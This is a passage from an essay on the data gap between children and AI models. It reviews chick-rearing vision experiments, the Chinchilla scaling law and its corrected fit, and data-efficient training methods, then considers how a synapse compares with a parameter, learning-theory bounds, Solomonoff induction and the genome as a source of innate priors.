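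The comparison with people is indirect because Aw and colleagues compared their model with other systems and assumed that people would score close to 100%. The clips also did not test object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Infants learn this, and a model would need memory of more than two frames to show it.

### Newborn chicks and transformers in the same chamber

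A basic problem with comparisons to children is that researchers can't control everything a child has seen, whereas they can with chicks. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used results from chicks that hatched in darkness and grew up alone in white chambers. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object for all 11 new angles.

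The team then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded pictures of what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They trained vision transformers, image models with few built-in assumptions about space, on 80,000 of these pictures. The main version learned to produce similar representations of pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other. It recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did.

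The chicks and the models had the same surroundings, the same objects and the same basic task. Several other things differed:

- **The number of pictures.** At ten pictures a second, 80,000 pictures cover a little over two hours. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 a day, or 3 million in a week. But the models went through their pictures 100 times, which makes 8 million viewings.
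- **Control over the view.** The chicks chose where to go and what to look at, while the models received recordings from a simulated chick.
- **The test.** The chicks showed recognition by where they stood. For the models, the team trained a final layer on 11,000 labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 angles, and tested it on the remaining one. The models still matched the chicks when the labels covered only one angle. Without any labels, a version of the model did better than chance.

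The result shows that a world with only one object contains enough information for a transformer to learn to recognise that object from new angles. The labels make the test easier for the models, so transformers may still learn less efficiently than chicks overall. Convolutional networks, which have more spatial structure built in, did 7 points better than the main transformer, so some built-in priors probably help even here.

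Later work in the series supports both learning and built-in knowledge. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, extend the comparison and propose that vision develops by gradually fitting itself to patterns in space and time. The quality of the data also matters to chicks. In the three experiments of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. However, *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks continue to treat hidden objects as existing even when what they see contradicts this. We would expect a learner that only fitted its data to give up that belief.

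*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes a stricter comparison, in which a machine must also develop the chick's preference for the object it grew up with. The machine would then need no final layer trained on labels, because researchers could tell what it recognised from where it went, as they do with chicks.

### Method, test or data

Most of the million-year shortage seems to come from the learning method. In Orhan's two studies, increasing model size and image resolution along with the amount of video reduced the requirement by five orders of magnitude or more. The test accounts for at least two orders of magnitude, because doubling the number of labels lowered the 2021 estimate by that much. These reductions overlap, so they can't be added. ImageNet is also an odd measure of human vision, because many of its categories are dog breeds that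 plenty of people with excellent eyesight can't tell apart.

The number of hours explains much less, but the kind of data may still matter. A head camera records what is in front of a child but not exactly where the child looks. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) uses eye-tracking to crop each frame to the part toddlers were looking at, and reports that their gaze helps a model learn about objects. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) suggests that infants may also benefit from seeing the same few objects repeatedly, such as their own cup at every meal.

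Models trained on a single child's video and speech were only slightly better than chance at matching names to objects on a white background, although psychologists use similar pictures to test infants. Neither a poor test nor too few labels can easily explain this result. CLIP scored 99%, so a network can do this with enough varied data. A child manages with far less variety, which suggests that the child has a better learning method or more useful priors.

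*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) cites the chick and SAYCam studies as evidence that networks learn about as efficiently as brains in narrow, like-for-like comparisons, and asks why they need so much data in practice. Part of the answer may be that the comparisons are narrow. Matching a chick at recognising a rotated object is weak evidence of how much data a machine would need to plan a journey or learn a board game from a short explanation.

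## How much data a brain-sized network would need

Orhan's larger image models needed far less video than his smaller ones, which fits a popular explanation that people learn from so little data because their brains are enormous. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, some 60 times as many as DeepSeek-V4 has parameters. The best-known scaling law for language models gives a way to test this explanation, as well as the amount of data that developers would normally choose for a network of that size.

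### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final loss of these models with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The three terms have separate meanings:

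- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. Text is never fully predictable, so it is above zero.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data and a limited number of training steps.

Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a team at Epoch AI rechecked the fit by reading 240 of the results off the colours in a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, and one of the original lead authors confirmed this.

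| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats, about 0.16 nats higher than a perfect predictor's.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

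Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger network must train on fewer tokens. Suppose we make the network 1% larger and cut the tokens by 1%. The second term of the law falls by about α% of its value, and the third rises by about β% of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Combining this with N × D = C/6, where C is the compute budget, gives

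N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

In the corrected fit, the two exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate and their ratio should stay nearly constant. At Chinchilla's budget, the ratio is 18 tokens per parameter, usually rounded to 20. The original fit implied about 70, although two other methods in the same paper had given roughly 20.

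This was a large change from earlier practice. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It did better on nearly every task. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice held up under variations of the original analysis.

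For 100 trillion parameters, the rule gives 2 quadrillion (2,000 trillion) tokens. That is about 60 times the corpus for DeepSeek-V4, and twice the figure from Rose and Gildert of Sanctuary AI, who assumed ten tokens per parameter. Using the formulas directly instead of the rounded rule gives 1.3 quadrillion tokens with the corrected fit and 26 quadrillion with the original. For a network this large, a small difference in β changes the answer twentyfold. Besiroglu and colleagues say that, for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. For a brain-sized network, that means 0.4 to 4 quadrillion tokens.

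These figures assume a dense network, which uses every parameter on every token. Many large language models are now sparse, and the brain may be too, since only a small share of its neurons fire strongly at any moment. Sparse networks need more tokens per active parameter. Suppose a dense network needs 40 tokens per parameter, as Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggested at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that using only one parameter in 32 multiplies this by six, and that the move to a much larger scale raises it by another 50%. The network would then need about 350 tokens per active parameter.

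A sparse network with 100 trillion parameters would use 3.1 trillion of them at a time, so it would need 1.1 quadrillion tokens. Applying the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the active parameters would give only 63 trillion. Sparsity greatly reduces the computation in this example, but the data requirement stays close to that of a dense network. If the brain has 250 trillion synapses, as some estimates suggest, the data requirement rises to 2.7 quadrillion tokens.

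None of these figures is a minimum. The rule gives the network size and amount of data that reach a certain loss with the least training compute, and developers often depart from it. DeepSeek trained V4 on about 670 tokens per active parameter. Extra data can make up for a smaller network, which takes less compute to run. Perhaps the brain is the opposite case, where a huge network makes up for very little data. Evolution could produce a larger brain that needed more food, but it could not easily give children more years to learn.

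### What size can save

The law limits this trade. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the third term does not contain N, so adding parameters cannot reduce it.

Frank estimates that the average twelve-year-old has heard about 81 million words, which is a little over 100 million tokens. The table shows how far the loss of a network with unlimited parameters would be above that of a perfect predictor.

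| Training tokens | Corrected fit | Original fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (average twelve-year-old) | 2.47 | 2.16 |
| 530 million (well-read 20-year-old) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4) | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An excess of 2.47 nats means that the network typically gives the correct next token about 8% of the probability that a perfect predictor would, compared with about 85% for Chinchilla. A network with 100 trillion parameters would be less than 0.01 nats worse than one with unlimited parameters, so making a brain-sized network larger would barely improve its predictions.

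A larger network can also reach the same loss with less data. When a network has the best split between parameters and data, the second and third terms are nearly equal. Unlimited parameters remove one of them, which roughly halves the excess loss. An unlimited network could therefore match the original network's loss with about seven times less data under the corrected fit, or about eight and a half times less under the original fit. The saving is larger if the original network was small for its data. If we count only DeepSeek-V4's active parameters, an unlimited network could match its predicted loss with about 430 billion tokens instead of 33 trillion, a 77-fold saving. That is still thousands of times more language than a child hears.

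Even with unlimited parameters, a network would still need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss of Chinchilla, a model from 2022. That is 1,900 times as many as the average twelve-year-old has heard. If this formula describes how brains learn, brain size explains only a small part of the data gap.

### Why the formula may fail at this scale

The models used to fit the law had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A child's 100 million tokens are a fiftieth of the smallest training set, and the brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 6,000 times the parameter count of the largest model. A brain gets about one token of speech per million synapses, whereas the models usually had several tokens per parameter.

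A few of the original runs had more parameters than tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. Including them changes β to 0.452 and B to 12,530, which raises the excess at 100 million tokens to about 3 nats. The uncertainty in that value of B is several times B itself, so the estimate is unreliable. Still, the runs most like a brain in having few tokens per parameter did worse than the law predicts, while the brain-size explanation requires them to do better.

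Distant extrapolation is unreliable even when a scaling law fits its data well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other values of the law's constants that fitted at least as well as the usual ones. They then extended each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Training a dense brain-sized network on 2 quadrillion tokens would take two million times Chinchilla's compute, which is far beyond the range they tested.

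The constants also describe only standard transformers predicting one kind of text. A learner with better priors might have a much smaller B. To match Chinchilla on a child's data with β unchanged, it would need a B about 16 times smaller. This is consistent with the law, but the lower data requirement would then come from the priors rather than the size of the network.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained their models on each piece of text at most once. The third term therefore combines the effects of too little text and too few training steps, and a learner can reduce this term somewhat by going over the same text many times.

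### When data is scarce and compute is plentiful

In the first large study of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text several times helps, with diminishing returns. Up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as useful as new text. They extended the Chinchilla law by replacing D with an effective amount of data,

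D' = U + U × R*(1 − e^(−r/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of extra passes and R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, D' can never exceed (1 + R*) × U, however many passes the model makes. Muennighoff's team put R* at about 15, which means that a child's 100 million tokens could count for at most 1.6 billion.

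The ceiling depends on the learner and the corpus. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that R* falls as models grow and as they get more new tokens per parameter. With a fixed corpus, a larger model has fewer tokens per parameter, so the two effects almost cancel, and their fitted formula gives an R* of about 30 for 100 million tokens at almost any model size. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, thirty times as much data lowers the excess loss from 2.47 to about 0.7 nats. Repetition would therefore help much more than increasing the model's size, but not enough to match Chinchilla.

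That result assumes that repetition never does harm, but it often does. A model that sees the same text too many times starts to memorise it and predicts new text less well, which is called overfitting. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass was worth 87–102% as much as the same amount of new text. Repeated text lost value with every further pass, and lost it fastest when the model had few training tokens per parameter. On a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The paper's fit implies that, with 500 million different tokens, the best model has only 164 million parameters and makes about five passes, and that a larger model or more passes would make predictions worse.

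Chai and Xiong describe the loss added by repeating text instead of using new text as 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of parameters per distinct token. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports a penalty that rises faster than the ratio of a model's capacity to its data. For a brain-sized network making a second pass over a child's 100 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of more than 50,000 bits per byte. Guessing bytes at random gives a loss of only eight bits per byte, so this formula clearly can't hold at that scale either.

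Better training can prevent much of the harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With standard settings, their best result was 3.75 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual strength. Larger models now did better every time, and the loss followed the formula

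L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. An unlimited number of parameters would therefore bring the loss down to 3.43.

They then improved on this with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. They estimated that an ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size, would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much data to match the single model of unlimited size and 5.17 times as much to match the ensemble. Without extrapolation, the largest single model they trained performed as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five such models performed as well as it would with 3.75 times as much.

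This is a much better test of the brain-size explanation than the Chinchilla law, because 200 million tokens is close to what a teenager has heard. Larger models did better once the training suited their size, but the gains soon became small. By Kim and colleagues' formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters was within 0.04 nats of one of unlimited size. They estimate that a perfect predictor would have a loss between 1.89 and 1.96 nats on this text, so even the unlimited ensemble has an excess loss of more than 1.2 nats.

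Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with only 100 million tokens, about the amount in the child's row of the table. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After a few cycles, each new copy was also trained to match the predictions of the one before it. The final system combined up to 128 copies, giving more weight to those that most improved predictions on text none had trained on. After 960 passes, its loss was 2.99 nats, and the team estimates that a standard model would have needed 12.9 times as much data to match it.

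The corrected Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 4.29 nats for 100 million tokens and unlimited parameters, but Mandal and colleagues achieved a much lower loss with copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Differences in the text and the tokenizer may explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that the scaling law overestimates the lowest loss that a learner with a lot of computation can reach on a child's amount of text.

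Other methods use the scarce text to generate more. Kim, Kotha and colleagues followed up their 2025 study with *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), in which another model wrote up to 32 new versions of each document. This helped as much as having 1.48 times the data. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting reasoning that led from one piece to the next helped as much as having 1.80 times the data. But Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the added text, was itself trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from its training data.

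*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) avoids most of this problem. The method finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, trains a model to write the second when given the first, and uses that model to produce new documents. In runs of up to 1 trillion tokens, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much unique text. The method still used an outside model to help find the pairs.

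A few studies have also trained models on abstract patterns, such as grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, before showing them any language. This can help when added to the usual training. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that, for the same total compute, it never beat training only on natural language, even when that meant more passes over the same text.

| Method | Real tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
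|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 200 million | 2.29× |
| The same with an unlimited ensemble | 200 million | 5.17× |
| 32 rewritten versions of each document | 200 million | 1.48× |
| Documents extended with written reasoning | 200 million | 1.80× |
| Combined copies from one or more training runs (q0) | 100 million | 12.9× (16× on three question-answering tests) |
| Ensemble given further training in mathematics | 4 billion | 17.5× |

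We can't multiply these gains together because the studies measured them against different baselines. The last row also starts from a Llama model that had already been trained extensively. The largest gain when training from scratch is about 13-fold on loss, but a network with unlimited parameters would need a gain of about 1,900-fold to match Chinchilla under the corrected law. These methods are recent, so further gains may be possible. But the gains so far came mainly from better training and from combining models, and making each model larger contributed only modestly.

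### Branwen's catapult

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen proposes that larger networks would do far better if developers trained them very differently. They would train a network with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, using a very high learning rate and strong regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage memorisation).

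Training a network is a little like rolling a ball through a landscape where height represents the loss. With small steps, the ball settles in the nearest valley, which may be narrow and fit the training examples but work badly on anything new. Very large steps throw it out of narrow valleys until it lands in a broad one, where the solution is more general. Branwen calls this catapulting. A network trained this way would perform poorly for most of its training and memorise few of its examples, but would end up generalising as people do.

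The idea would explain why people remember almost nothing from their first years, although they learn a great deal in them. It would also explain why language models remember enormous amounts of text, yet small changes to a question or picture can still fool them. Branwen suggests that the brain gives up accurate memory for better generalisation, and that current networks do the reverse.

Nobody appears to have tested this at the proposed scale, and Branwen rates it "unlikely". Branwen suggests training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then testing it on arithmetic, small pictures and examples designed to fool networks. Even with 100 trillion parameters, one pass over 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what Chinchilla took. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters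 alone would occupy 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

The closest evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues showed that very large networks can learn well from little text if regularisation is strong enough, as Branwen expected. Mandal and colleagues also raised and lowered the learning rate during training, which helped. But the improvement was gradual in both studies, and in Kim's it had nearly stopped at 1.4 billion parameters. For Branwen to be right, something new must happen in networks at least a thousand times larger. Small networks trained on artificial problems can improve suddenly, learning the general rule long after they have memorised their examples. No one knows whether this can happen with language and a child's amount of data.

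The evidence from brains about the importance of size is mixed. Branwen points out that some people grow up with normal abilities after losing half the brain in early childhood, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, can seem competitive with some people on some tasks. Size could still be the reason people learn from so little data, because the Chinchilla law predicts that halving the brain would do almost no harm. A network with 50 trillion parameters is still far larger than 100 million tokens can make use of. But the same law predicts that a network with about 40 billion parameters would come within 0.1 nats of the loss of an infinitely large one. That makes it hard to explain why people evolved 2,500 times as many synapses, when the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Perhaps a child learns from much more than words, or synapses and parameters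 are not equivalent.

### Whether a synapse is a parameter

A synapse and a parameter each set the strength of a connection between two units, and learning changes both. There are good reasons to think a synapse should count as less than one parameter, and some reasons to think it should count as more.

A network can use the same parameter in many places. An image model may have one set of parameters for detecting a vertical edge and apply it across the whole picture, but the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Synapses are also noisy, and may store only about five bits each, while developers usually train parameters at 16 bits or more. (Many models still work well after their makers round the parameters to four bits, so this difference may matter little.)

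Comparing the brain with a speech recognition model also suggests that a synapse is equivalent to less than one parameter. The parts of the human cortex that process sound contain roughly a billion neurons, or about a trillion synapses at 1,000 per neuron. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech nearly as well as people do with about 1.5 billion parameters, which would make one parameter equivalent to several hundred synapses. But those parts of the cortex also recognise voices, follow music and locate sounds, so the true number is probably lower.

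Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. They needed networks with five to eight layers, which suggests that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. If so, counting synapses alone would understate the brain's capacity. But much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to thought. Similarly, engineers need more than 20 numbers to describe the physics of a transistor, even one that serves only as an on-off switch.

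Branwen finds it hard to believe that a synapse is worth thousands of parameters. If it were, GPT-3 would have less than 1/100,000 of the brain's capacity, and it is difficult to say what the rest of the brain could be doing that would take another 99,999 GPT-3-sized models.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of data a brain-sized network needs depends heavily on the ratio of synapses to parameters. If a synapse is worth ten parameters, the network needs 20 quadrillion tokens. If 100 synapses are worth one parameter, it has 1 trillion parameters and needs 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4 already has more parameters and training tokens than that, though it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. If the second ratio is right, developers have already built networks about as large as a brain, and these still need far more text than a child does. The ratio doesn't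 affect the 2.47 nats, because that figure assumes unlimited parameters.

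## What evolution supplies before learning begins

Making a network larger does little to close the data gap between children and language models. Another possible explanation for the gap is that children don't start from nothing. Evolution has shaped nervous systems for more than half a billion years, while developers usually start a network from random parameters. Childhood may be only the last stage of the learning that made people intelligent.

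### Why the task alone doesn't fix the amount of data

Suppose someone has to learn which of 1,000 kinds of mushroom are poisonous. There are 2^1000 possible answers. If the learner treats them all as equally likely, knowing about 999 kinds doesn't help with the last one, because two answers still fit and the mushroom is poisonous in one of them. A learner who expects similar mushrooms to be alike in toxicity might need only a few dozen examples, if that expectation is right, and one who already knows the whole list needs none.

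In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) uses the "no free lunch" theorem to explain that every learning method does badly on some kind of data, so every learner has to restrict what it can learn.

Learning theorists have calculated how much such a restriction helps. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the standard result for a learner that considers a finite number of hypotheses:

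m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

- H is the set of hypotheses, or possible rules, that the learner considers, and |H| is how many there are.
- ε is the error rate we are willing to accept on new examples.
- δ is the chance we are willing to take that the training examples mislead the learner and the error rate ends up higher than ε.
- m is the number of training examples that is enough to guarantee this.

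The formula holds if one of the rules in H is perfect, the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and the learner chooses a rule that fits all its training examples. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sets out the proof. A rule with an error rate above ε gets all m training examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

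If b bits of the rule are unknown, there are 2^b hypotheses, and ln|H| is about 0.69b. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) counts a model's hypotheses in the same way, from the number of parameters and the bits used to store each one. The table shows the result for an error rate of 1%. Its last column uses a second formula, (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives for cases where no rule in the set is perfect. In that formula, ε is how much worse the learner may do than the best rule in the set.

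| Unknown bits | Examples if one rule is perfect | Examples if none is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 70 million | 14 billion |
| 1 billion | 70 billion | 14 trillion |
| 500 trillion (100 trillion synapses at 5 bits each) | 35 quadrillion | 7 quintillion |

Confidence is cheap by comparison. Setting δ at 1% adds only about 460 examples to the middle column.

At one example a second, it would take about a billion years to see the number of examples in the middle of the last row. A twelve-year-old has been awake for 200 million seconds, which at that rate is enough to guarantee a 1% error rate only if no more than about 3 million bits are unknown. So either children have very little left to learn, or they learn much more from each second than the formula guarantees. It is quite possible that they learn more, because the guarantee holds even for a learner that picks carelessly among the rules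 that fit, and one second of experience can answer many questions at once. But successive seconds of a life are far from independent, so each may add less new information than a separate example would.

We therefore can't use the formula to find the least data a child or a machine could manage with. But in the formula, the amount of data needed for the guarantee is proportional to the number of unknown bits, so a prior that settles 999 of every 1,000 bits in advance reduces that amount a thousandfold.

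### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, devised a prediction method that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, instead of a small set of hypotheses chosen in advance. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight, and combines the programs' predictions according to these weights.

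In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor's total error is finite. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit on the expected total as K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data with the right probabilities. If K is a billion, the expected total stays below about 700 million however long the data continue, so the expected error can reach 0.01 on at most 70 billion predictions. The table gives the same number, but here the examples don't have to be independent. We can't use the limit to predict when the learner will become competent, because it doesn't specify when the errors will occur.

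K also depends on the programming language. A program that generates kitchen scenes would be shorter in a language with a built-in command for simulating solid objects. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* uses conditional complexity, K(x|y), to describe this kind of help. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can also use y. If x is the world a child must learn about and y is what the child inherits, K(x|y) may be far smaller than K(x).

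No computer can carry out the full calculation. There are more than 10^90 possible programs of 300 bits, which is only about 38 characters of text, and some of them never stop running. A computer can only approach the answer from below, and there is no way to tell how close it has come.

Even a close approximation can lose the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average loss is η bits higher than the ideal predictor's. In a single environment, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant factor. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 40 bits, that is about a billion, while the ideal predictor's total error would be at most 28. To show this, they took an opening sequence that is very rare overall and made the predictor guess at random for a long time after it. This barely changes the average loss, but it causes a very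 large total error in an environment that always begins with that sequence.

If we instead average over environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is only about η. A learner can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in rare situations. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for important but rare kinds of task.

### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

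A list of the brain's connections would be far too long to fit in the genome. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would fill 17,000 genomes. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that specifying the connections of the cortex alone would take five to six orders of magnitude more information than the genome can hold. Simple animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which of them connect needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

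But 0.75 gigabytes is a lot of prior knowledge by other measures. It is six times what Landauer estimated a person remembers from a whole life, and 500 times what Mollica and Piantadosi estimated a speaker knows about a language. In the formula for a finite set of hypotheses, each bit fixed in advance reduces the number of examples needed by about 70 at an error rate of 1%, so 0.75 gigabytes, or 6 billion bits, could reduce it by about 400 billion.

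The actual saving must be smaller, because the genome also specifies the liver and the immune system, and much of it has no known function. Its total size is also a poor guide to intelligence, since the mouse genome is nearly as large. People and chimpanzees differ in only about 1% of the letters that biologists can match between the two genomes. That is some 30 million letters, or 7.5 megabytes, not counting longer stretches that only one species has. The genetic differences that let human children learn so much more than young chimpanzees may therefore contain very little information.

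*Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* uses the genome's size as an upper limit on the complexity of the human learning algorithm, but notes that knowing that a simple algorithm exists gives almost no indication of how hard it is to find.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador argues that most of what animals do is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, a colt can walk within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Even a clever learning algorithm would have little time to produce these abilities. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection also favours animals that are born more capable. Suppose two species reach the same adult ability, but one is born with 98% of it while the other is born with 50% and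 takes a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will survive to reproduce.

The genome can't list the connections behind these abilities, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so it must contain rules for making them. One rule might connect every cell of one type to nearby cells of another. Zador thinks the bottleneck may be an advantage. Short rules can't record every detail of the ancestors' surroundings, so they may keep mainly what was useful in many different situations. Weight decay has a similar effect on a neural network.

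The argument is strongest for spiders and weakest for people, who spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, as Zador acknowledges. But innate structure can also guide learning. When rat pups first explore an open space, cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, already form a map of it. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the pups learn what each map contains. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but must learn to recognise individuals.

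Shuvaev and colleagues tested the bottleneck on artificial networks by training a small network, the "genome", to generate the parameters of a larger one. The small network receives labels for two of the large network's units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the large network's trained parameters. They then measured how well the large network performed with the generated parameters and no further training.

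| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time in each case. So a short set of rules can contain a good deal of skill, although the human genome would need compression hundreds of times stronger than this.

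The results for sample efficiency were less encouraging. The photograph network started ahead, but from that point it learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A "genome" made for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. Using the photograph network's rules for only the first layers did help with photographs of house numbers. These layers usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful in many kinds of picture.

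This is a limited test of whether evolution could produce faster learners, because the team selected the rules for how well a network performs before training. Selecting them for how quickly a network learns something new might give a different result. The experiment does show a way to pass past experience to a new learner in compressed form.

### Evolution as training and evolution as search

If evolution works like the earlier training of a network, an estimate of the data a human needs should include evolution's data. A child's experience would then be like the short final stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a new job, and comparing a childhood with a model's whole training corpus would leave out the human's earlier training. A developer starting with a randomly initialized model would have to supply what both evolution and childhood provided.

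Evolution can also be read as a search for a good learner. Byrnes holds that it supplied the brain's learning algorithm, its large-scale architecture, the settings that control learning at different ages, and its rewards, such as the pleasure of food and the pain of a burn. In AI, the closest counterpart is the decades of research that led to today's networks and training methods. DeepSeek-V4's total of 33 trillion tokens excludes the data used in that research's failed experiments. On this reading, once researchers had found an algorithm as good as the brain's, each new machine would need only about one childhood of experience.

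These two readings give wildly different totals:

| What we count | Amount, in twelve-year childhoods |
|---|---|
| One child's own experience | 1 |
| One line of ancestors over 600 million years | 50 million |
| 10^21 animals alive at any time over the same period | 5 × 10^28 |

The larger totals greatly overstate what a child inherits, because an animal's memories die with it. Its descendants receive its DNA, which selection changes only through which animals reproduce. The genome can hold no more than 6 billion bits, however many lives went into shaping it. A child's optic nerves carry that many bits in just over six minutes at LeCun's later rate of one byte a second per fibre.

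This seems to favour Byrnes's reading, since a few megabytes could hold an excellent learning algorithm but only a tiny part of a lifetime's sensory data. The abilities that interest us most also support this reading. Children learn to read, drive and play chess, but selection can't have stored these skills because no ancestor had them for nearly all of evolution. It could have stored useful knowledge about objects, places and other people, though, and experiments with video games suggest that such priors make new tasks much easier. The newborn chicks' belief that hidden objects still exist suggests that some of this knowledge is innate.

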